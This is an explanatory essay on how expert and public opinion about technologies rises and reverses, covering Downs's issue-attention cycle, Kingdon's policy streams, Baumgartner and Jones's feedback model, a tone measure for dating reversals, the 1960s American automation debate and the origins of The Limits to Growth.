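# How fast expert opinion about technologies reverses, and why: automation to AI

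## What an issue-attention cycle is and how a reversal is measured

Opinion about a technology sometimes turns from optimism to alarm, or back, within a few years. Officials, journalists or voters have changed their minds, or observers have expected them to, about automation, nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, and economic growth as a national goal. Artificial intelligence is the current case. Political scientists and economists have studied such swings since the early 1970s, mostly as part of the wider question of why a few problems get attention from the press and the government while many others, some just as serious, get almost none.

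Anyone who studies these swings has to distinguish salience from tone. Salience is how much attention an issue gets, or how high people rank it among other issues. Tone is whether what people say about a technology is favourable or unfavourable. A reversal is a change in the dominant tone, in either direction. Salience can collapse without a reversal, so someone who says a scare is over may only have noticed that news coverage stopped.

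### Downs's five stages

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of rising and falling attention in "Up and Down with Ecology", published in the magazine *The Public Interest* in 1972. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the half of the article that sets out the theory. Downs began with the observation that American concern about the environment had risen sharply within a few years, much faster than the environment itself had changed. He thought most domestic problems follow the same course, which he called the issue-attention cycle and divided into five stages.

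1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups already worry about it, but the public does not. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this point than they are by the time the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public aware of the problem and frightened by it. People are confident at the same time that society can solve it fairly soon.
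3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices by large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and they also let millions of people get around.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others are just bored. By then another issue has usually reached its own alarmed discovery.
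5. The post-problem stage. The issue lingers with little attention and occasional revivals.

Downs let the length of each stage vary from one issue to the next, so his theory predicts the order of the stages but not their timing. The theory is also about how much attention an issue gets, which falls in stage four because people have learned what a solution would require. Attention can fall without anyone concluding that the problem was solved or was never real.

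Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three features. First, most people do not suffer from the problem. The sufferers may number in the millions, but they usually make up less than 15% of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. For example, American car owners and highway lobbies gained from a rule that kept fuel taxes from paying for public transport. Third, the problem is not exciting, or has stopped being exciting. Riots on the nightly news held the public's attention, and interest in the problems behind them fell sharply once the riots, or the coverage, stopped. A problem that hurts most people directly, or that keeps producing spectacular pictures, should hold attention for longer, so a forecast about concern over AI would have to start with whether AI does either.

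Downs also claimed that attention never falls all the way back to its original level. While interest is high, governments set up agencies, programmes and policies, and these almost always outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a 1960s "War on Poverty" agency that kept running programmes, some of them successful, after poverty had faded as a central public issue. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has yet to discover.

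### How his forecast for the environment fared

According to the conservative blog Power Line, Downs expected the environment's cycle to run longer than most. Polls from the following years offer mixed evidence for this. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of American surveys, begins with a 1965 Gallup poll that asked people which three of ten national problems the government should attend to most. Only 17% picked pollution, which put it ninth. Gallup asked again in late April 1970, just after Earth Day, and 53% picked it, second only to crime.

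When the pollster Louis Harris asked people to name the two or three biggest problems without giving them a list, mentions of pollution fell sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment. On this measure, public concern about the environment rose and faded within a decade, much as in the issue-attention cycle.

People gave quite different answers when asked directly about pollution. The share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in the autumn of 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%. In 1977, 47% said the government spent too little on the environment and 11% said it spent too much. Asked to choose between higher prices and taxes or more pollution, 68% chose to pay, up from 60% two years earlier. Support was weaker when the choice was between pollution control and jobs and industrial production: 29%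 chose pollution control, 42% chose jobs and production, and 18% called both important. Still, these figures don't suggest that the public had changed its mind.

The gap probably exists because answers to open questions partly reflect the news. People name what they have recently read about, and the environment had received little prominent coverage since 1972 apart from occasional oil spills. Political scientists have another explanation of fading concern, the thermostatic model, in which people ask for less once policy has delivered. It does not fit the 1970s polls, because the share of Americans who called pollution very serious was rising even though nearly six in ten thought in 1976 that the country was making progress against it. Johnson and colleagues did find something like it in 2005 when they compared American states, with concern falling where policy came with a real improvement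 in water quality.

Environmental concern rose again in the 1980s and peaked around Earth Day's twentieth anniversary in 1990. In a newspaper column, the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1995) described the press as back at the bottom of the cycle, with journalists covering the environment on one obligatory day a year. She expected the subject to become hot again. Yet Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, from about the same time, describes the need for a healthy environment as a settled matter for Americans. So attention rose and fell at least twice while opinion remained stable. It is harder to say whether the cycle ran "longer than most", because none of these surveys measured how long attention to other issues lasted.

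### A test on 2,071 changes to federal agencies

Downs based his cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for it in data in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to record every organisation that the government founded, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these 2,071 events by policy area and decade, and found that nearly every area had a clear peak.

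| Decade | Areas that peaked then, with the share of each area's events that fell in that decade |
|---|---|
| 1930s | Public works 53%, commerce 33%, agriculture 32% |
| 1940s | Defence 61%, housing 34%, international affairs 32% |
| 1950s | None |
| 1960s | Welfare 40%, transportation 31% |
| 1970s | Environment 67%, energy 54%, health 44%, justice 44%, education 37%, economic policy 34%, natural resources 29% |

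The New Deal, the Second World War, the War on Poverty and the energy crisis are all visible in these peaks. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Agency activity and public concern peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve areas they could match. Agency activity peaked one decade later in four areas, including the environment, and before public concern only in welfare.

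Their most quoted result bears on Downs's claim that attention settles above its old level. Activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. That average covers only five areas, which are defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation. Areas that peaked in the 1930s had no earlier decade for comparison, and areas that peaked in the 1970s had no later one, which excludes the environment, the issue Downs wrote about. Education's total activity also peaked in the 1970s, so it qualifies only if the peak is dated by new foundings, 33% of which came in the 1960s, more than in any other decade. The decades also differ in length, since the "1930s" cover under seven years and the "1970s" run to mid-1982. Per year, transportation had about 2.1 events before its peak decade and about 1.8 after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is missing from the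 five, fell from about 2.3 events a year to 1.5. In defence and welfare, the yearly rate roughly doubled. Activity was probably higher after the peak in most areas, but the 66% figure does not reliably show how much attention an issue keeps.

A count of agencies founded or replaced shows when a government thought an area worth acting on, because each event has a date and usually takes a law or something like one. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that officials can reshuffle agencies without changing any policy, and that a policy can change inside an agency that keeps its name, as happened when the Army Corps of Engineers changed its approach to the environment. Many of the later events are replacements of existing bodies, which made up 38% of events in commerce in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Most importantly, the count doesn't show whether opinion was favorable, since an agency that promotes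 reactors and an agency that regulates them would each add one event. A tally by decade also cannot show a change of opinion that takes three years.

Peters and Hogwood also found a gap in Downs's theory, which leaves unclear whether the public learns the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If the public learns it before, the issue can fade and leave nothing behind. If the public learns it after, there is already an agency with a budget, staff and clientele, and these remain when people lose interest.

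### Why attention seldom becomes law

The political scientist John Kingdon studied that interval between attention and action in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about the federal government in Washington. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) summarize his argument in *Multiple streams analysis*. Kingdon described three processes, which he called streams, that run side by side, each at its own speed. He rejected the textbook sequence in which politicians spot a problem, officials draft options and politicians pick the best.

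In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to another. A focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as an accident, can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought that the attention rarely lasts unless the event confirms a worry people already had. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups slowly develop proposals. They circulate, criticise and trim drafts until a proposal looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. The politics stream concerns whether the people in power want to act, which can depend on an election, a change in the balance of Congress or their sense of the national mood.

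A law becomes possible when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called that short period a policy window. Because a proposal takes far longer to prepare than attention lasts, its advocates, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, generally have to prepare it first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon, lists the usual reasons: the problem seems to have been fixed, people decide that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no proposal wins out over its rivals. Only the passing of the crisis is a matter of attention in Downs's sense, so a window can close while the public is still worried.

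Kingdon's framework is easier to apply to a law that has passed than to one that might. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that critics fault its users for loose definitions and inconsistent measurement. They found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 that set out to apply it. There is no agreed measure of how wide a policy window is, so calling one "open" is a judgement about three separate things, and it helps to say which of them is in doubt. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats implementation as a distinct phase after adoption, with its own obstacles that often leave a gap between the adopted policy and the outcome.

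### Images, venues and why change comes in bursts

Downs explains why attention fades, and Kingdon explains why it often produces nothing. Neither says much about why a policy that has stood for decades can fall within a few years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study that question. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2000) describes long calm periods in which a small group of specialists and officials controls a policy area, an arrangement they call a policy monopoly.

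The policy image is the commonly held picture of what an issue is about. Generous poverty programmes are easier to defend when people see them as giving children a fair chance than when people see them as government hand-outs. The venue is the institution with authority to decide, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a local council. Rules about who may take part let insiders dismiss critics as uninformed or irresponsible. While the image and the venue are stable, a push in one direction meets a push back, and policy barely moves. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback.

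Under positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely, as when people buy a share because its price is rising. If politicians sense that voters are worried about guns, for example, they talk about guns more, which makes voters worry more, and this can go on for quite some time. Critics who have lost in one venue can also take their case to another, where the old insiders have less control. Tobacco is an example of both processes. Cairney and Zahariadis trace how its image changed from a popular product that brought jobs and tax revenue to a public health "epidemic". Baumgartner and Jones note that legal theories promoted by the attorney general of Mississippi led to a defeat that cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. The case most often described in these terms is nuclear power, which press coverage turned against while most scientists stayed in favour.

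In their account, the two kinds of feedback do not operate on the same issue at the same time, but each makes the other inevitable. During a burst, politicians redesign institutions, which then keep the new policy steady. This claim is much stronger than Downs's remark that agencies outlive the interest that created them. Later policy scholars, including Gupta and Jenkins-Smith, have raised three main objections to Downs, and the claim is close to one of them, that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. An agency that has to issue rules, for example, gives reporters and lobbyists a reason to come back to the issue. The other two objections are that he ignored links between issues, which can raise or suppress attention, and that he divided the cycle into too many stages.

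The objection about links is fair, though Downs did allow that parts of a faded problem may attach themselves to a new one. In the 1970s the energy crisis conflicted with environmental protection, and by 1977 Americans accepted more strip mining for coal by two to one. The complaint about stages is hard to answer. Downs himself wrote that the third stage turns into the fourth "almost imperceptibly", so no observer could date the boundary. A count of articles can show a rise, a peak, a decline and the level at which coverage settles, but not every issue follows this shape. Holt and Barkemeyer found in 2012 that press coverage of climate change came in a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its old low level.

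### Putting a date on a reversal

All of these theories need a measure of tone before they can bear on a reversal. The usual method is to sort a set of statements, such as newspaper articles or poll answers, into favourable, unfavourable and neutral, and to compute for each year:

tone = (favourable − unfavourable) / (favourable + unfavourable)

Tone is the number of favourable statements minus the number of unfavourable ones, divided by the total of the two, with neutral statements left out. It runs from +1, when every statement that takes a side is favourable, to −1, when every one is unfavourable. In the 1977 answers on environmental spending, 47% said "too little" and 11% said "too much", so tone was (47 − 11) / (47 + 11), or +0.62, in favour of spending more. A reversal is dated to the year tone changes sign.

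The numbers in the next table are invented. They stand for newspaper articles about an imaginary technology.

| Year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Articles that take a side | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 44 | 36 | 80 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 54 | 126 | 180 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 200 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 28 | 72 | 100 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 | −0.40 |

Tone reverses from friendly to hostile in year 3. Attention peaks in year 4, and by year 6 there are a tenth as many articles as at the peak and half as many as at the start, but their tone is the same as in year 3. The technology has gone through most of Downs's cycle with only one reversal. If an accident put it back on the front pages in year 7, the coverage would presumably start out hostile, not friendly as in year 1.

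The example also shows the measure's weaknesses. In year 6, tone would turn positive if five negative articles had been positive, while in year 4 it would take 51. A sign change in a year with few articles is therefore weak evidence, and one that lasts a single year may be noise. The formula also gives the year of a reversal but not its length, which depends on the starting point chosen. This reversal took two years counted from year 1, when tone was most positive, but one year counted from the last year of positive tone.

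### Three groups, three dates

It matters whose statements go into the formula. Technical experts are the scientists and engineers who work on a technology, and a survey is the direct way to learn their views. Elites are the officials, politicians, executives, journalists and public intellectuals who shape what is said about it, and a count of newspaper articles mostly records what they say. The public is everyone else, and polls measure its opinion.

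These groups can change their views at different times. In Downs's pre-problem stage, some experts are already alarmed but the public has not noticed the problem, and the press turned against nuclear power while most scientists did not. In Kingdon's scheme, specialists prepare the proposals, politicians decide whether to act, and the public supplies part of the mood that politicians try to read. Public alarm produces no law if no proposal is ready, and a government can be busy with an issue that few voters would name, as the federal government was with welfare in Peters and Hogwood's data. Because the groups influence one another, as Baumgartner and Jones describe for politicians and voters, each group's shift has to be dated separately to show which moved first.

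The records are also of unequal quality, because newspapers come out every day but pollsters repeat a question only when someone wants it repeated. As of 1977, Gallup had apparently not repeated its 1970 question about pollution. Changes in public opinion therefore can't be dated as precisely as changes in elite opinion, which makes it tempting to use press coverage as a measure of what everyone thought.

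Averaging the tone of experts, elites and the public can date a reversal to a year in which none of them changed sides. Suppose that experts' tone stays at +0.3 throughout. Elites' tone turns negative in year 3, at −0.2, and falls to −0.6 in year 4. The public's tone falls from +0.3 in year 3 to +0.1 in year 4 and turns negative in year 5. The average of the three groups is +0.13 in year 3 and −0.07 in year 4, which dates the reversal to year 4.

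## The automation debate and why it ended, 1961 to 1966

In the early 1960s many American officials, journalists and intellectuals believed that machines were about to take over most of the country's work. By the end of 1966 most of them had stopped discussing the idea. Automation strictly meant automatic controls, computers and machines that relieve a worker of directing each step, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) that people used the word for almost any change that saved labour.

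### One premise, two moods

Hopeful and fearful writers alike expected machines to produce almost unlimited output with very little human work. According to a retrospective in The American Interest, the sociologist David Riesman worried about how people would fill their free time and proposed a federal Office of Recreation. *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would make everyone in the United States, in effect, independently wealthy. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who popularised the study of machines that correct themselves through feedback, had predicted that similar machines would cause unemployment that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

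Much of the evidence on both sides consisted of striking examples. In 1963 *Life* magazine printed a photograph of a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Daniel Akst notes in *Automation Anxiety*, his history of the period, that 180 of these machines were in use nationwide. Even if each one had replaced 18 workers, they would have eliminated 3,240 jobs in an economy with about 70 million.

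The alarm about automation assumed a limit to what people want. Without one, unlimited output need not lead to mass unemployment, because people might buy more as machines make more. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended this assumption against Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner extended the same growth to $224,000 a century later and could not picture families spending it. Simon answered that people would think of something. He was calm about jobs even though he had forecast in 1956 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

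### Clever machines or weak demand

Unemployment made the fear of automation plausible. Congress ordered an inquiry, and its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966), traced the rise in unemployment to the end of the Korean War. Unemployment was then about 3% of the labour force, and after each later recession it settled at a higher level than before. It rose again in 1961, and Akst puts its peak in the Kennedy and early Johnson years at 7%.

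Warnings about automation greatly overstated job losses. In the *Detroit Free Press* article *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, James Robinson (1965) recalled predictions from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10% in 1965. John Snyder, president of the manufacturer U.S. Industries, had claimed that automated machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week, or about two million a year. Labor Department economists later estimated that manufacturing had lost an average of 187,000 jobs a year in the 1950s. Across the economy, 1.5 to 2 million jobs did disappear each year, but that total included jobs lost because firms went bankrupt or customers stopped buying their products, and it left out new jobs.

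Economists disagreed about why unemployment stayed high. Structuralists held that technology had changed the kind of worker employers wanted, so the unskilled would stay jobless however much the country spent. Their opponents held that total spending had grown too slowly to employ everyone. The government should retrain workers or support them without work if the structuralists were right, and cut taxes or spend more if they were wrong. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books describes the odd alliance on the structuralist side. Conservative writers and Federal Reserve officials liked the theory because it made deficit spending look pointless, and left-wing writers liked it because it made the whole economic system look unworkable.

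The economist Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the structuralist theory in lectures in 1964. The theory implied that unemployment should have become more concentrated in particular regions and among the unskilled. Solow found that regional variation had not increased between 1950 and 1960, and that the proportions of unemployment between occupations and between industries had not changed. Ben Seligman, a union research director, took the structuralist side in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary. He wrote that output had lately grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled, because industries such as cars and steel were too mature to expand much. Both men could be right about the facts, since the unskilled had always had more unemployment and Solow showed only that their disadvantage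 had not grown. They disagreed about whether faster growth would create jobs for them.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that took the structuralist argument to its conclusion. Its 35 signatories included Seligman, Heilbroner, the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. Only a handful worked on computers or automation, so the memorandum shows what a group of mostly left-wing elites believed and is weak evidence of what technical experts thought. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Nearly all the text is about cybernation.

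The committee began with productivity, or output per hour of work. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than either the historical or the postwar average, and the committee expected it to grow even faster. Some durable machines already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker they replaced.

The committee then turned to unemployment, which had officially stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade and was around 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers. It thought these figures were too low because the government did not count people who had given up looking for work. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number. It also calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 on its own.

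The committee inferred from this that unemployment was high because machines were improving faster than many people could keep up with. Most people get an income only through a job, so people replaced by machines buy less, other workers then lose their jobs, and factories that could supply everyone stand partly idle. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking and that no ordinary policy could restore it.

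The figures don't support the last step of the committee's argument. The committee estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Economists who blamed weak demand made similar calculations and concluded that the government should raise spending by that much. The committee concluded that the government never could, because it had recently failed to do so. The committee also cited the share of national income going to the poorest fifth of Americans as a sign that a permanently depressed class was forming, but that share had barely moved in two decades, from 4.9% in 1944 to 4.7% in 1963.

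The main proposal was to replace unemployment insurance and relief with an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. For the transition, the committee wanted 100,000 extra teachers trained each year, at least $2 billion a year of public works, up to a million cheap homes a year and higher taxes on excess profits. It would have let the government use licences to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation, but it did not want to slow it down. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, rejected the transition programme because they thought machines would fill the new jobs too.

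The White House replied on 6 April. Lee White, a presidential lawyer, listed what Johnson was already doing, including the War on Poverty, a committee on the economic effects of defence cuts, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" and did not mention the guaranteed income. Johnson had already asked for the commission on 9 March, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), so it was not a response to the memorandum. The hearings in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) show that senators had introduced a bill for one in July 1963. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready before alarm peaked. Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964.

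### What the commission tested

The commission had fourteen members, including union leaders, executives and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Snyder, who had made the claim about 40,000 jobs a week, served until he died in April 1965, and the head of IBM took his place. Only two members were economists, and one of them, Solow, had already published his case against the structuralists. The commission was therefore not neutral on the structuralists' argument, although the union leaders signed the report too.

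On the first page of its first chapter, the commission described the view that the United States was close to a glut of productivity that would make paid employment obsolete, and wrote, "We dissent from this view." In the same paragraph, it also rejected the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

Its first test was productivity. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Without farming, the postwar rate was 2.5%. Farm productivity had risen sharply, largely because millions of people left the land. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The memorandum's 3.5% was also close to the postwar trend. Output per hour doubles in 22 years at 3.2% a year and in 20 years at 3.5%.

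The commission concluded that technological change had sped up, but without any sharp break. In a study of 20 major innovations, the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. The commission thought a sharp break was unlikely in the next decade because any discovery that would matter much by 1975 was probably already in commercial development.

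The industry survey came from the Labor Department, although The American Interest credits it to the commission. In 1964 the department studied 36 large industries, which employed almost half of all civilian workers. It saw no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them during the coming decade, and in six more it expected computers only in the offices. The other 14 might use computers to control production, and eight of these, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updated the work in 1966 to cover 40 industries, and the commission used it as a supporting study. The survey was good evidence against an imminent takeover by computers, but its forecasts covered only five to ten years.

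The commission's explanation of unemployment rests on a sum. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output has to grow by:

growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours worked

For the late 1960s the commission expected economy-wide productivity to grow by 2.8% a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9%, and hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4%. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Since the war, unemployment had tended to fall when output grew faster than this kind of threshold and rise when it grew more slowly.

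| Period | Output growth per year | Unemployment at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–53 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 1953–60 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 1960–65 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

This sum can't show who was right, because unemployment rises in the same way whether productivity grows too fast or output too slowly. The evidence against the structuralists came after Congress cut taxes in early 1964. Spending rose, and unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% by the time the commission finished. The least educated, whom Seligman had said growth would never reach, gained most. In 1965 alone, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

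The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It pictured the labour market as a queue of workers, with employers hiring from the front and moving further back as demand rises. Technology helps determine who is at the back, and total spending determines how far back employers go.

The projections for 1975 are weaker evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 88.7 million people in work, 18.3 million more than in 1964, with factory employment up by 14%. But the commission had asked it to rule out another period of slow growth, so it assumed 3% unemployment. The projections could indicate where people would work if there were enough jobs, but not whether there would be enough.

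The commission rejected the committee's diagnosis but recommended something surprisingly close to its remedy. It asked Congress to fund about 500,000 public service jobs, at an initial cost of perhaps $2 billion, and to study a "negative income tax", under which the Treasury would pay families whose income fell below a set floor. Versions of the idea would have cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The commission wanted it to relieve poverty, since welfare offices commonly took away a dollar of aid for every dollar a family earned. The case for an income floor therefore didn't depend on automation, although fear of automation had helped publicize the idea and was now fading.

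### The war and the end of the debate

The mood had begun to change before the commission reported. By February 1965, when Robinson wrote his article, manufacturing had added more than a million production workers over three straight years of growth, and unemployment was below 5%. He called automation a "surprisingly tame pussycat". Bell, whose commission had just held its first formal meeting, told him, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it." One newspaper is weak evidence for the press as a whole, but robots were supposed to have emptied Detroit's car plants, yet General Motors employed only 4,000 fewer people than in the record year of 1955.

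That article also helps to separate the effect of the tax cut from that of the Vietnam War, because it appeared a month before the first American combat troops landed, when the recovery was already under way. Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress created the commission and 4.0% when the commission finished (the Conversable Economist (2014) gives 5.0% and 3.8%), and it later fell to 3.4%. The August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed that unemployment would survive another war like Korea. The answer was now clearly no, although a war is an imperfect test because it also takes young men out of the job market. The commission worried that unemployment would return with peace.

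The debate was over by the time the commission's report came out. The report gave an official reason to stop worrying, but most people had already stopped. The American Interest describes the debate as ending "almost in an instant", with Vietnam and civil rights taking its place. This resembles the decline in Downs's cycle, except that people lost interest because unemployment, the figure that had alarmed them, fell, rather than because they had learned what a solution would cost. It is hard to tell how far the public had shared the alarm. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that the vast majority of people accepted technological change as beneficial, but he cited no poll.

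### What the commission left open

The commission had refuted the claim that machines were already causing mass unemployment and would soon make most workers unnecessary. A reviewer of its report, writing in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, pointed out that it had avoided a different question, whether machines could ever do lasting harm to workers as a group. His example was the horse. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and a commission on their future in 1907 could have reported steady growth in both work and feed for them. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Output per horse on farms soared as the horses disappeared, and no amount of government spending would have saved their jobs. The reviewer did not expect a democracy to let this happen to people. He argued that once machines do most work better and more cheaply, what matters is how income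 is divided between workers and the owners of machines, and that the committee had at least raised that issue.

Economists have never fully settled the debate over technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, analysed all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that use the term. They found a surprising consensus that technology may cause unemployment. They also found that the debate grew narrower and more technical over time but intensified in periods of public anxiety. The term became common in English-language books in the 1920s and the Depression. In the 1960s economists argued over the related idea of structural unemployment, and in the past twenty years much of their research has moved to "skill-biased technological change", meaning technology that favours skilled workers. A search for "technological unemployment" alone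 can therefore miss parts of the debate that used other terms.

Küsters and Schneider also found that most definitions are brief and vague. Some economists mean a rise in the overall unemployment rate, and others mean the loss of work in particular occupations, so the same data can confirm or refute the idea. The commission denied that technology was raising the overall rate but called it a major factor in displacing particular workers. It warned that even if Black and other nonwhite workers kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their unemployment rate in 1975 would still be about two and a half times the average. Five members, including the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

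Automation began to hurt factory workers badly after the recession of 1973–74, when the debate was mostly over. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had helped shift attention from abundance to scarcity. Between 1990 and 2010 the United States lost 6.3 million manufacturing jobs, more than a third of the total, though some economists blame trade for most of those losses. The collapse in total employment that the committee had predicted never happened. But the median earnings of men without a high school diploma fell by 66% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, according to a study that Akst cites. In 1966 the commission had identified these workers as last in line for jobs.

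## From expected abundance to The Limits to Growth, 1967 to 1976

The alarm about automation was over by the end of 1966, but the belief in coming plenty lasted a little longer. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of tables and scenarios for the next thirty-three years. In their main scenario, as The American Interest describes it, members of the lower middle class would earn between $82,000 and $164,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars by 2000 and work about two-thirds as many hours as in 1965. Kahn and Wiener sketched nine versions of a four-day week, none longer than 30 hours, and expected most people to spend their free time on sport, chess, music, languages or serious travel. They allowed for surveillance and environmental calamity but were overwhelmingly hopeful. They also worried that so much leisure would give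 people vulgar tastes.

In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, a widely debated forecast, concluded that continued growth would probably end in collapse.

### The turn before 1972

Alarm about the environment had been growing well before *The Year 2000*. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, about the harm pesticides did to wildlife, came out in 1962, two years before the Triple Revolution memorandum. In the same period, protesters stopped construction of a nuclear reactor at Bodega Bay in California. *The future's not what it used to be*, a dissertation, follows the decline of American enthusiasm for technology from 1957 to 1970 through protests like that one, the student movement at Berkeley and the hippies. At Berkeley the computer punch card became a symbol of depersonalisation, and some students burned their course registration cards along with their draft cards. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population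 Bomb* followed in 1968, and Earth Day in April 1970 brought these worries together in one movement.

The dissertation relies partly on underground newspapers and rock lyrics, which record the views of a small and vocal group. But Gallup's polls also showed a surge in public concern about pollution in the late 1960s, and Downs published his article on that surge in 1972, the same year as *The Limits to Growth*.

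The book grew out of the Club of Rome, an informal association of businessmen, scientists and civil servants. *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026) traces the Club to a 1965 speech by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, which impressed Alexander King, head of science at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In June 1970, according to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), the Club invited Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had built computer simulations of factories, supply chains and cities, to a meeting in Bern. He sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home, according to *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025). A team under his former student Dennis Meadows then developed the model with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. The lead author of the book, a popular account of this work,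 was Donella Meadows, who later wrote the 1995 column on how the press had dropped the environment.

### How long reserves last when use grows

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, began with a point of arithmetic. Geologists often express the known reserves of a metal as the number of years they would last at the current rate of use. Call that number *s*. If use grows by a fraction *r* each year from a starting level *U*, total use after *T* years is *U*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The reserves amount to *sU*, so they run out when the two are equal, which gives:

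T = ln(rs + 1) / r

Meadows and colleagues calculated how long reserves of the main minerals would last if use kept growing, using American government figures from 1970. Reserves that would last 100 years at constant use last about 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. The formula is ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*, where *r* is the annual growth rate and *s* is the number of years reserves would last at constant use. Five times the reserves would last about 92 years, only twice as long.

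| Resource | Years at constant use | Years if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |

The formula assumes that use keeps growing until the last ton is gone, but rising prices would curb it before then. Meadows and colleagues knew this and built a separate model of a metal like chromium that included prices, better mining and substitutes. In that model the metal stayed affordable for 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 years.

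### What World3 contains and why it collapses

World3, the main model in *The Limits to Growth*, tracks population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution for the world as a whole, not by country. It treats all nonrenewable resources as one resource and all long-lived pollutants as one class. About a hundred causal links join the quantities in feedback loops. Two of these loops drive growth, because more people have more children and more factories make more machines for new factories.

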